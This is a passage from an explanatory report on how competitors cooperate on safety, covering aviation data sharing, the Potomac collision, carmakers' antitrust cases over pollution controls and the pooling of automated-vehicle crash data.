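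The companies did not deny knowing about the accidents, but argued that they had taken every reasonable step and that labelling each cap might not have been technically possible. Weinstein refused to dismiss the case. He held that the manufacturers could be liable as a group if the families proved that the companies were jointly aware of the risk and jointly able to reduce it. The families would also have to show that one of the six companies had probably made each cap. Each company would then have to prove that it had not made the cap.

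In *Hall*, the other lawsuit, the families could name the maker of each cap, and Weinstein dismissed each family's claims against the manufacturer that had not made the cap in its case. Joint safety work did not by itself make one company pay for another's product. Weinstein was deciding only whether the claims could proceed, not whether anyone was liable. He also warned that a rule suited to an industry of five or ten producers might be unreasonable for one with thousands.

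That limit gives little protection to a new industry, which often has only a few companies. Weinstein wrote that joint liability should not be seen as "punishment" for setting up industry-wide institutions. But the association's accident figures were among the best evidence of what its members knew, and a company reading the opinion might well decide that it was legally safer not to pool accident data with its competitors. The families in *Hall* also brought an antitrust claim, alleging that the companies had conspired to eliminate competition over safety, but the court dismissed it because they had filed it too late.

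Injured people have also sued trade associations for setting inadequate standards. Defoe explains in *Trade Association Tort Liability* that these cases traditionally depended on whether the association controlled its members, and that earlier courts tended to find associations not liable. An association that enforces its standards may therefore be easier to sue than one that only offers advice, which gives associations a reason not to enforce them. Yet weak enforcement was the main defect of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

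### What lawsuits contribute to safety

Ignorance is not a reliable defence either, because Weinstein applied the usual rule that a manufacturer is responsible for dangers it knew about or should have discovered with reasonable care. A company that refused to join its competitors in studying a hazard might have trouble explaining why it knew less than they did. Companies that take part can point to accepted industry practice, as Responsible Care's members could. But Weinstein noted that industry practice influences the standard of care without determining it, and that courts have found whole industries careless.

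Keeping safety records secret also harms people. If a law had made the association's accident figures confidential, the families in *Chance* would have found it much harder to show what the manufacturers knew, and the manufacturers would have had less reason to change the caps.

The available evidence suggests that liability usually encourages safety. Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies* describes research by Viscusi and Moore on large US manufacturers in the early 1980s. Manufacturers facing greater liability risk tended to invest more in product safety, except where insurance costs were exceptionally high. Galasso and Luo found that when states limited doctors' liability, companies patented fewer medical devices in those states.

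Publicity can have a similar effect even when manufacturers are not held liable. In 2009, a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT scans. Courts cleared the scanner makers because hospitals had set up the machines incorrectly. But patent applications for radiation safety then more than doubled relative to those for other scanner technology, and the makers' trade association issued common standards for warning about excessive doses. A confidential reporting system might have kept the accidents out of the newspapers.

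Brookings also describes the case of Vitek, a maker of jaw implants that went bankrupt in 1990. Its patients then filed more than 600 lawsuits against DuPont, which had only supplied the polymer. DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants because they earned too little from those sales to justify the risk. Patenting of implants then fell about 35 per cent below the level it would have reached had it kept pace with other medical devices. A company asked to contribute data to a competitor's safety work may weigh the risk in a similar way, although these studies measured patents and investment, not whether companies shared records.

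### Reports that nobody punishes

Aviation depends on people reporting mistakes that others may not have noticed. For example, a pilot who drifts to the wrong altitude and quickly corrects it may be the only person who knows why it happened. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents in the United States. Its final report on a collision near Washington, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), describes the main ways of collecting such information.

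| Programme | Where the data come from | Who can use them |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Voluntary reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others | The public, once analysts have removed identities |
| Aviation Safety Action Program | Voluntary reports, mainly from airline pilots | The airline and the shared national pool |
| Air Traffic Safety Action Program | Voluntary reports from controllers | The FAA's air traffic organisation and the shared pool |
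| Flight Operations Quality Assurance | Aircraft data recorders | The airline and the shared pool |

The FAA and NASA set up the first of these reporting programmes in 1976. NASA runs it, so pilots can report a mistake without giving the FAA their name, and the FAA's own rules prohibit it from using the reports in enforcement actions. In the airlines' programme, a committee from the company, the pilots' union and the FAA reviews the reports. Air traffic controllers have similar protection from discipline.

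These promises protect the person who reports, but an airline also has to worry about who else might read the reports. *Protection of voluntarily submitted information* (49 U.S.C. 40123) forbids the FAA to disclose volunteered safety information if the agency finds that disclosure would discourage people from supplying it, that the information helps the FAA do its job, and that keeping it confidential is consistent with the agency's safety responsibilities. A newer version of the section extends the ban to any third party that receives the information from the FAA. A companion statute, *Limitation on disclosure of safety information*, restricts the release of voluntary reports under freedom-of-information law.

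The FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001), issued as Part 193 of the federal aviation regulations, sets out how the agency protects this information. The FAA first issues an order designating a type of information as protected. If it later receives a subpoena for that information, it asks the company or person that supplied it whether they object. The FAA releases the information only if it and the supplier both agree, or if a court orders it to.

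This protection has several gaps:

- A court can order the FAA to hand the information over.
- It does not cover reports that the law requires.
- The FAA may publish summaries without names to explain why it wants to change a rule, and may disclose more where its safety responsibilities demand it.
- The FAA rule's definition of an agency leaves out Congress and the courts.
- The ban applies to the FAA and to those who receive information from it. It does not make the airline's own copy privileged, so an injured passenger can still ask the airline for it in discovery.

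Removing identities from safety reports may protect an airline more effectively than the statute does, because a report with no airline, flight number or date is of little use to a lawyer who needs to prove what one company knew.

### A neutral holder for the data

Airlines pool their safety data through a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, receives the data, removes identifying details and combines what remains with radar, weather and airport records. Members see the results on a dashboard, where an airline can compare its record with those of other carriers without reading any competitor's reports.

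ASIAS grew from 42 participants in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024, including 45 airlines. Its members guard the data closely. Even the NTSB has only limited access, under an agreement with the programme's executive board. When the agency investigated the Washington collision, it received only general summaries of the voluntary reports.

Airlines probably find it easier to share safety data than companies in most other industries would. They compete mainly on fares, routes and service, so a report about a confusing approach to an airport gives a competitor almost no commercial advantage. Every airline also suffers if passengers become afraid to fly.

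### How much did the safety team achieve?

Safety data prevent accidents only if someone acts on them. In the late 1990s, US airlines, aircraft manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to agree on what to fix first. Its members include the FAA, NASA, Boeing and the main pilots' and controllers' unions. Specialists studied one type of accident at a time, such as crashes in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground. They listed measures that might have prevented each accident and rated how effective and practical each measure was. Members then adopted the highest-rated ones, mostly without waiting for the FAA to require them.

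Such a method can rank remedies by how much they would reduce total risk. Suppose one type of crash accounts for 25 per cent of the risk of death, a warning device would prevent 60 per cent of those crashes, and airlines can fit it to half their aircraft. The device should then reduce total risk by 7.5 per cent (25% × 60% × 50%). A cheaper training course that reaches every pilot but prevents only 20 per cent of the same crashes would reduce it by 5 per cent.

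The team aimed to greatly reduce the risk of dying on a US airline flight, and that risk fell steeply over the following decade. It is hard to say how much of the fall the team caused, because airlines were also replacing old aircraft with safer ones, and the FAA made some of the most useful equipment compulsory, including devices that warn pilots of approaching terrain. The team had recommended those devices too, which makes its influence hard to separate from the regulator's.

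Chance also affects the safety record when accidents are rare. An industry that averages two major crashes a decade has about a 14 per cent chance of having none in the next ten years, even if nothing improves. But the good record lasted much longer than ten years. According to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the 2025 Potomac collision was the country's deadliest air accident since November 2001.

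The team's joint choice of remedies contributed more to the early improvement than the pooled data did. ASIAS was still small in 2012, well after much of the improvement had happened, and the team's early work relied heavily on investigations of past accidents.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, false readings from a single sensor caused an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the system.

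Pooling airline data could have done little to prevent the first crash. The aircraft had been in service for less than eighteen months, so airlines had not had time to accumulate a record of failures. Boeing held the crucial evidence, which concerned this one aircraft. Boeing belonged to the safety team, but its membership did not give other members access to its design decisions.

Better reporting might still have helped. The day before the Indonesian crash, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely, but their written report omitted much of what happened. After the crash, the decision whether to ground the MAX fell to the regulator, which let it keep flying until a second one crashed. Sharing incident reports among operators cannot replace a regulator's own examination of a new design.

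### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines collided near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The jet was landing on a runway that airliners used only occasionally, and the helicopter was following a published route that passed beneath the approach. A helicopter flying at the maximum permitted height over the Potomac's eastern bank would have been about 75 feet below a landing aircraft.

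The aviation system already had much evidence that the route was dangerous. Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of those encounters, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The counts do not show which encounters broke a rule, because controllers may let aircraft fly close together when a pilot reports seeing the other one. But pilots were also filing about 18 confidential reports a year of close calls with helicopters there.

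Part of the problem was the choice of measure. Airliners carry equipment that tells the crew to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, and ASIAS collected records of these instructions. Pilots near Reagan National received 13.9 of them per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, so the airport looked safer than average. But the equipment stops giving these instructions to a descending aircraft below 900 feet, so the records missed the danger closest to the runway. The equipment still gave milder warnings at lower altitudes, but about half of the airliners using the airport did not record them.

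Radar offered a better measure. An FAA system scanned radar tracks for risky encounters. ASIAS could use the system's data but did not actively monitor them, and PSA had no access to them. The system flagged 874 encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near collision. According to the NTSB, the reviewers focused more on whether anyone had broken the rules than on how great the risk had been.

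The Army did not belong to ASIAS and had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data. On the stretch of the route where the collision happened, 260 of 523 helicopter flights exceeded the altitude limit at some point. Helicopter operators in general seldom knew that they had set off alarms in airliners. One operator changed its procedures when it found out. A data pool that removes identities is poorly suited to giving such warnings, because they require telling a particular operator about a particular flight.

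Some people had already understood the danger and warned of it, so more sharing would not have been enough. After a near collision in 2013, a group that included the airport's controllers proposed moving or closing this part of the route. The group repeated the proposal in later years and asked the FAA to mark the most dangerous places as "hotspots" on pilots' charts. The FAA did not move the route, and it refused to mark the hotspots because it used that term only for movement on the ground. Some FAA staff told investigators that they feared retaliation for raising safety concerns, even though the agency had promised in its formal reporting programme not to retaliate.

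The NTSB found that the probable cause of the accident included the FAA's placement of the route and its failures to review the available data and to act on recommendations. It listed the lack of effective data sharing only as a contributing factor. That distinction seems right, since the FAA had both the information and the authority to move the route. Within about six weeks of the collision, investigators had analysed enough of the existing data to recommend closing that part of the route whenever aircraft were using the runway.

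The NTSB has recommended that the FAA define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of where such encounters occur. It also wants the FAA to notify everyone involved in a near collision promptly, while the data still exist. Pilots may stop voluntarily reporting their mistakes if the reports become public, but these changes need not weaken the protection for those reports, because radar records an aircraft's position whether or not anyone files one. Publishing the counts would also make it much harder for the FAA, or for an airline facing a lawsuit, to claim that it did not know a route was dangerous.

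## Carmakers' agreements on pollution controls

Antitrust enforcers have twice accused carmakers of working together to hold back improvements, an accusation nobody made against the airlines that pooled their data. In both cases the carmakers were cooperating on equipment to clean exhaust fumes, and the authorities accepted that some of that work was useful. The American case began in 1969 and ended in a settlement that left the facts undecided. In the European case, three groups of companies admitted in 2021 to taking part in a cartel, and two of them had to pay a total of €875 million.

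### Free patents for every carmaker

On 1 July 1955, US carmakers signed an agreement through their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. Each company let the others use its pollution-control patents royalty-free, including patents it applied for later, and they exchanged technical reports on their research. State of Washington's *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint* (1970), a brief from fifteen states, reprints the court order that describes this agreement.

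The arrangement looked public-spirited. A pollution control does the most good when every car has it, and under the agreement no company could keep a good one to itself. According to Time's *Autos*, a report on the lawsuit that followed, the federal government had encouraged carmakers to develop such devices together. One device, developed by General Motors, fed unburned gases from the crankcase, the lower part of the engine, back into the cylinders. Every carmaker fitted it, free of royalties, from the 1963 models onward, and it added $5 to $10 to the price of a car.

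On 10 January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association under the Sherman Act. It charged that since 1953 they had agreed to "eliminate all competition among themselves" in developing and installing pollution controls, and to stop competing for other people's patents on them.

Free sharing can remove a company's reason to move first. Suppose a device costs $10 million to develop, and a carmaker that installed it a year before its rivals would gain $30 million in sales and goodwill. Acting alone, the carmaker would come out $20 million ahead. If it had to give the device to its rivals and install it only when they did, it would have no head start and would lose the $10 million.

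The five firms that needed a common test all wanted it, but the carmakers may not have wanted the device, even though they too could have split the cost. Each of the two later exhaust systems cost the buyer up to $50, and most of the benefit of cleaner air went to other people. Each company probably feared that a rival would fit a device early and show regulators that every carmaker could do it. A promise to fit devices at the same time would remove that fear.

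The government alleged that the companies made such a promise. It said they could have installed the crankcase device a year earlier but agreed to wait. It also said that executives had falsely claimed it was technologically impossible to put new exhaust controls on all 1966 models, and that the companies relented only because outsiders had developed similar equipment. Time named two outside firms with such systems, W. R. Grace and American Machine & Foundry. The carmakers rejected both systems and used their own.

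Outside inventors threatened any agreement to go slowly, which may explain why the government also objected to how the carmakers bought patents. An inventor would hope that one carmaker would pay extra to be first. But if the carmakers appraise the patent jointly, and none will buy it unless the others can have it on equally good terms, none has a reason to pay extra.

### A settlement without a verdict

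The companies denied all of this. Chrysler said the charges would "inevitably inhibit" the joint work on pollution that the government claimed to want. Before suing, the government had presented evidence to a grand jury for eighteen months, and the jury returned no indictment (*United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*, U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1970).

After eight months of negotiation, the two sides agreed on a consent decree, a court order that settles a case without a trial. Many states and cities objected because they wanted the companies to admit liability, an admission they could use in their own suits for triple damages. The companies refused to settle on those terms. Attorney General John Mitchell defended the settlement, arguing that a trial might take ten years. The judge approved it on 29 October 1969.

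The government's case therefore produced no finding that the carmakers had conspired, and no ruling on whether their agreement was illegal per se or had to be judged under the rule of reason. The decree is better evidence of what the government feared than of what the companies did. Its terms are still useful because the drafters had to distinguish the cooperation they wanted to allow from the cooperation they wanted to prohibit. The court relaxed those terms thirteen years later in its *Modified Final Judgment* (1982).

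| What the carmakers might do together | 1969 decree | 1982 version |
|---|---|---|
| Delay installing a device | Banned | Banned |
| Exchange confidential applied research | Banned, initially for ten years | Ban dropped; lawful joint research allowed |
| Tell a regulator whether they could meet a standard, or by when | Banned without the agency's written permission, initially for ten years | Allowed |
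| Agree that no company will give a regulator its own view | Banned | Banned |
| License one another's future patents in advance | Banned | Allowed if they send the Justice Department a copy |
| Share basic research and test methods | Allowed | Allowed |

The rule on joint statements protected the regulator's sources of information. If every carmaker signs the same letter calling a standard impossible, a carmaker that could meet the standard has no need to say so. The 1982 version of the rule allowed joint letters, provided each carmaker remained free to write its own.

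The 1969 decree also required the carmakers to license their existing shared patents, royalty-free, to anyone who asked. This kept the benefit of sharing old inventions and extended it to outsiders, while giving each company a reason to develop new ones.

The line between methods and plans was harder to draw in practice because the same association handled both. The 1982 judgment lists the papers that the association's technical panels had exchanged. One panel discussed how to measure nitric oxide and correct the reading for humidity. On 17 December 1968, American Motors, Chrysler, Ford and General Motors told another panel about the pollution controls they proposed for their 1970 models. This was less than four weeks before the lawsuit and well before those cars went on sale. Sharing a method for measuring nitric oxide reveals little about how clean a rival's next cars will be, but a company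 could use a presentation like this one to work out how little it needed to do.

In August 1981 the Justice Department and the carmakers agreed not to renew the bans on exchanging research and making joint statements, but the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected. That November Judge Curtis (1982), in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc.*, set the deal aside because the Department had skipped a procedure that required it to explain the change and invite public comment. A year later the court entered the version in the table, which was to last five years.

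### How big a tank of AdBlue?

The European case concerned diesel cars, whose engines produce harmful nitrogen oxides. One way to remove them is selective catalytic reduction. The car sprays a solution of urea and water, sold as AdBlue, into the hot exhaust. The urea breaks down into ammonia, which reacts with the nitrogen oxides on a catalyst to form nitrogen and water. The process uses up the AdBlue, so the driver has to refill a separate tank, and three quantities depend on one another:

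*distance between refills = tank size ÷ AdBlue used per kilometre*

Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, held regular technical meetings about these systems. On 25 June 2009 they agreed to use small tanks in Europe that would last 10,000 kilometres, according to the Polish-language summary of the European Commission's decision in the EU's Official Journal, *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji* (2021). For most carmakers this meant 8 to 10 litres, assuming that a car used 0.8 to 1.0 litres per 1,000 kilometres.

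Small tanks made cars lighter and left more room for other parts. But agreeing on tank size and range also limited how much AdBlue a car could use per kilometre. Suppose one company wanted to clean the exhaust more thoroughly and needed 1.5 litres per 1,000 kilometres. A 10-litre tank would run dry after about 6,700 kilometres, so the company would have to break the agreement by either fitting a 15-litre tank or falling short of the agreed 10,000 kilometres.

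The companies knew that, in some real driving conditions, using more AdBlue could remove more nitrogen oxides than the law required. They signalled to one another that they would not aim to do better than the legal standards. They also exchanged figures on AdBlue tank sizes, ranges and expected consumption for their models. A carmaker that had considered using cleaner exhaust to win customers now knew it did not have to, because its rivals would not try.

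The arrangement lasted until 1 October 2014, when the companies confirmed at a meeting that they could not agree on a uniform tank. Daimler reported the arrangement to the European Commission in December 2015, and Volkswagen applied for leniency in July 2016. The Commission announced its decision on 8 July 2021, in a press release that CleanTechnica reprinted as *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*.

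| Group | Fine |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen | €502.4 million |
| BMW | €372.8 million |
| Daimler | none; immunity saved it about €727 million |

Before reductions, each fine roughly equalled one year's European sales of the affected diesel cars. The Commission cut the fines by 20 per cent because this was its first cartel decision based solely on limits to technical development. It took off another 10 per cent because the carmakers settled, and Volkswagen received a further 45 per cent reduction for helping with the investigation.

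### Did the agreement make the air dirtier?

Nothing in the decision shows that it did. The companies never introduced uniform tanks, and the tanks they fitted were much larger than the ones they had discussed. The Commission did not determine whether the cars met the emission standards or did better than them. It found no sign that the companies had coordinated their use of "defeat devices", illegal software used to cheat emissions tests. It also dropped a separate charge about particle filters for petrol cars, for lack of evidence.

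BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* (2021) argues that the talks did not influence its products or harm customers. BMW says it put two AdBlue tanks in most of its cars. It also says the companies were trying to persuade the oil industry to build a refilling network, and discussed this openly with trade associations. It accepts only that there was "excessive transparency" between rivals.

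BMW has an obvious interest in this account, though the larger tanks support part of it. The tanks are no defence in law, because the Commission treated the agreement as a restriction "by object", meaning one so harmful by nature that nobody has to prove its effects. *Uncharted legal territory* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2021) explains that such an agreement breaks the law even if the companies never carry it out.

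BMW's account also does not easily explain why the carmakers signalled to each other that they had no plans to clean emissions better than the law required. Companies planning a refilling network need to estimate how much AdBlue drivers will buy, but they do not need to know that their rivals have no plans to exceed the legal standards.

### The cooperation that raised no concern

Because the case was the first of its kind, the Commission's competition department also sent the companies a letter, *Case AT.40178* (2021), listing eight kinds of joint work that it saw no reason to investigate further. The letter gives the department's view and is not a formal Commission decision.

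| Joint work | The department's reasons |
|---|---|
| Software platform for dosing AdBlue | Each company programmed it separately for each model |
| Concentrating joint development on liquid systems | Each could still develop and sell other technologies |
| Standard filler neck | Drivers could use any bottle or pump |
| Specifications for parts | They set minimum quality, and each company could demand more |
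| Quality standards for AdBlue | Producers could make one product for every car |
| Warnings to refill | Customers were unlikely to choose a car by its warning light |
| Planning a refilling network | Companies shared demand data only in anonymous, combined form |
| Common position on future laws | It was limited to influencing legislation |

In several cases the department added that it saw no sign of the work making the exhaust systems less effective.

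The companies were allowed to combine anonymous figures on AdBlue consumption to estimate how many pumps the country would need. But telling one another how much AdBlue they expected particular models to use was part of the infringement, because rivals could tell from those figures how thoroughly each company meant to clean its exhaust.

### Does the agreement set a floor or a ceiling?

The letter's comment on parts suggests a practical test for any joint safety work, which is whether the agreement discourages or forbids a company from doing better than the agreed standard. The minimum specifications for parts passed this test because each company could exceed them. The emission standards passed too, until the companies signalled that none of them would go beyond what was required.

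A shared test method usually sets neither a floor nor a ceiling on performance, because it only measures what each company has done. It can become a ceiling if it stops recording improvements. Suppose a crash test gives its top mark to every car that keeps the force on a dummy's chest below a certain limit. A carmaker already below the limit gets no credit for halving the force. Publishing the measured force as well as the mark would solve the problem.

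A shared device sets only a minimum standard if each company may fit a better one. The dosing software passed this test because the companies programmed it themselves, so any of them could choose to use more AdBlue. The 1955 patent agreement is harder to judge. It appeared to set no upper limit, since a patent licence does not stop anyone from building a cleaner car, but a company that improved on the shared device had to give the improvement away. The test must therefore also cover whether a company that does better can keep some of the reward. The 1969 decree addressed this by opening up old patents and stopping the carmakers from agreeing in advance to share future ones.

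A shared launch date can be a floor or a ceiling. If carmakers agree that every new car will have a device by 2030, the date is a floor, because any of them may fit it sooner. If they agree that nobody will fit it before 2030, the date is a ceiling. The US government alleged that carmakers made an agreement of this second kind over the crankcase device.

The test works less well when the product itself is the hazard. If air-taxi makers promise not to carry passengers until their batteries pass a fire test, they both set a minimum safety standard and limit output. Proposals for AI developers to delay releases raise the same difficulty.

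### When European law allows a restriction

In the EU, companies can defend an agreement that restricts competition by proving that it meets the four conditions of Article 101(3): it must bring an economic or technical benefit, give consumers a fair share of that benefit, impose only indispensable restrictions and leave some competition. The carmakers would have struggled to show that the restrictions in the tank agreement were indispensable, because any of them could have fitted a small tank to save weight without asking what its rivals planned.

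If the carmakers had instead agreed that every diesel car would use at least 1.5 litres of AdBlue per 1,000 kilometres, the cleaner exhaust would probably have counted as a technical benefit. The agreement might also have been indispensable, because a company acting alone would have made its customers refill more often for a benefit they could not see, and might have lost them to a rival. The companies would still have competed on price and performance, and any of them could have used more AdBlue than the minimum.

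Showing that consumers get a fair share is harder, since buyers would pay for the extra AdBlue while everybody breathed the cleaner air. Under the Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, a benefit to the wider public counts if the people who receive it substantially overlap with the people who buy the product. The guidelines give the example of drivers who buy less polluting fuel and also breathe the cleaner air.

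The guidelines also contain a limited safe harbour for common standards with a sustainability aim, such as reducing pollution. The Commission considers an agreement that meets its conditions unlikely to harm competition. To qualify, the companies must let any interested competitor help to develop the standard, and must not force it on those who stay out. They must give everyone fair access to the result and exchange no more sensitive information than the standard needs. Each company must also remain free to go beyond the standard, which is another form of the floor-or-ceiling test.

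To meet the last requirement, either the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the participants' combined market share must be no more than 20 per cent. In a new industry with only four or five producers, a group containing most of them will almost certainly exceed that share, so it would have to show that the standard meets the price and quality test. A standard outside the safe harbour is not automatically illegal, but the companies then have to defend it on its own facts. A group whose standard dealt only with accidents would also have to consider whether the standard had a sustainability aim.

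## What automated-vehicle companies can usefully pool

Companies can't directly measure how often their driverless cars will kill someone. They have to estimate the rate from the miles the cars have driven, which can take years because fatal crashes are so rare. Pooling the miles from every company would reveal little about any one company's cars. Companies can learn more by sharing descriptions of dangerous situations, figures on human drivers, test methods and crash reports.

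### How many miles are enough?

Call the death rate *R* per mile, and assume that every mile carries the same risk. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is then (1 − *R*)^*n*, which is almost exactly e^(−*Rn*) when *R* is very small. To show with confidence *C* that its rate is below *R*, a company needs a deathless record so long that a car with a rate of *R* would have only a 1 − *C* chance of achieving it:

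*e^(−Rn) = 1 − C, so n = −ln(1 − C) / R*

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate was no higher, automated cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which is −ln(0.05), or about 3, divided by the US rate. Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, had driven 1.3 million miles by then. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed about 12.5 years to cover the full distance.

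That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. The same method requires about 435 million miles if there is one death and about 578 million if there are two. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that the company would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, which would take 8.8 billion miles if the cars were as deadly as human drivers.

Injuries are much more common, so a company can test its injury rate with fewer miles. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, it would need only about 4 million injury-free miles. Either calculation assumes that the risk stays the same throughout. A company that rewrites its software or moves to a snowy city cannot be sure that its earlier miles reflect its current risk.

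### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact*, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. This is almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, and more than the minimum of about 250 million miles that follows from the 2024 rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles.

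Waymo still cannot claim to have passed the test, because its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car hit several vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another vehicle. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the crash still counts because the human death rate also includes people killed in crashes that their own drivers did not cause.

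The record on less severe crashes is much clearer. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which implies about three instead of 58. It also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury.

Waymo calculates these figures itself, using methods that its researchers have published in peer-reviewed journals. The latest of those papers, from 2025, covered 56.7 million miles. It found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re also compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries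 than human drivers. The reductions were almost as large when Waymo was compared with people driving the newest cars.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. They also had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, though nearly half of the Waymos that crashed were empty, so there were fewer people who could be injured.

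All this is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers do in the places where Waymo operates. It does not show the same for other companies' cars, and Teoh and colleagues caution that the results may not hold for Waymo itself in new locations. Their results already vary between cities, with Waymo's crash rate 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent below it in San Francisco.

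### Why a pooled average can mislead

Suppose five companies have each driven 55 million miles, for a total of 275 million. Four of the companies' systems cause 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, and the fifth company's system causes 3.0.

| System | Deaths per 100 million miles | Expected deaths in its own miles |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four safer systems | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| The dangerous system | 3.0 | 1.7 |
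| All five together | 1.0 | 2.8 |

The average fatality rate of 1.0 is below the human rate of 1.09, so the industry could truthfully say that its cars were safer than human drivers, even though the fifth system is nearly three times as deadly as they are. That system's maker would have the most to gain from pooling, much as the most polluting chemical companies had the most to gain from joining Responsible Care.

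Counting each company's deaths separately would not reliably identify the dangerous system either, because that system has about a 19 per cent chance of driving its 55 million miles without killing anyone. A regulator would do better to compare the companies' injury crashes, which happen often enough to show a difference within a few million miles.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that all companies' automated vehicles had driven about 300 million miles in the United States by the end of 2025. Most companies don't publish their mileage, so the paper divides Waymo's figure of roughly 170 million miles by Waymo's estimated share of the market. Two estimates of that share, 49 and 68 per cent, give totals of about 350 million and 250 million miles.

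On this basis, incidents involving injury or property damage fell from about 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. The cars may have become safer, but Waymo may also have driven a larger share of the miles. In June 2025, the government also stopped requiring companies to report many minor crashes, which would have lowered the rate even if crashes were just as frequent.

Pooling miles makes sense when the cars use the same driving system. If two taxi companies bought identical vehicles and software from one supplier and ran them on similar streets, each company's safety record would apply to the other's cars, just as one toxicity study can serve two makers of the same chemical.

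### Agreeing on how safe people are

Every company that wants to compare its cars with human drivers needs to know how often human drivers crash. That rate doesn't depend on any company's technology, so companies can work it out together without giving away an advantage. The rate they use also makes a large difference to the comparison, as two sets of figures for San Francisco show.

| Injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
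|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, data through June 2026 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2022–2024 | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% lower |

The two human rates differ by a factor of five. Waymo adjusts the human crash count upward to account for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that people never report to the police. It also gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars spend most of their time. Teoh and colleagues used unadjusted police reports and compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, including Oakland. Neither method is obviously wrong, but a company free to choose its own benchmark could change how safe its cars appear.

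Crash rates are also comparable only if they are counted the same way. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has had one crash in 100 miles. Waymo points out that using the per-vehicle rate for a company's cars and the overall rate for human drivers would make equally safe cars look twice as dangerous. Researchers from Waymo and elsewhere have published a shared checklist, called RAVE, for avoiding such errors and are developing it into an international standard.

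Even with a shared benchmark, regulators would have to decide which drivers the cars should outperform. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Comparing a car with that average shows whether replacing human drivers would reduce crashes, but a car could beat the average and still make mistakes that a careful driver would avoid.

### Two joint projects from 2019

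In July 2019, eleven companies published *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a 157-page guide to designing and testing automated cars. They included carmakers, the chip maker Intel and the Chinese technology company Baidu. BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen took part, although the European Commission was investigating them over AdBlue at the time.

The guide sets out twelve principles and explains how to turn them into technical requirements and tests. For example, a car that can no longer drive safely must be able to reach a safe condition, such as a controlled stop, and the guide describes what its sensors, brakes and software need to do. It does not contain the companies' crash data or reveal how well their systems perform. Anyone could read it, and the International Organization for Standardization based a technical report on it in 2020.

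Under the test from the AdBlue case, a guide like this sets a minimum standard, because it lists what a company should check and leaves the company free to do better. But the companies left out the hardest question, which was how low the crash rate had to be before they could start selling the cars.

In the same year, Ford, General Motors and Toyota founded the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium with SAE International, an engineering organisation that writes vehicle standards. The consortium takes on narrower problems and publishes recommended practices. The first covered how to select, train and supervise the people who sit in test cars and take over when the automation fails.

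The supervision of test drivers was a sensible place to start. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a video on a phone. Any company could supervise its test drivers poorly, however good its software was, and could correct this without revealing anything about that software. But as with the original Responsible Care code, companies can ignore the consortium's advice without penalty.

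### What PARTS learned about automatic brakes

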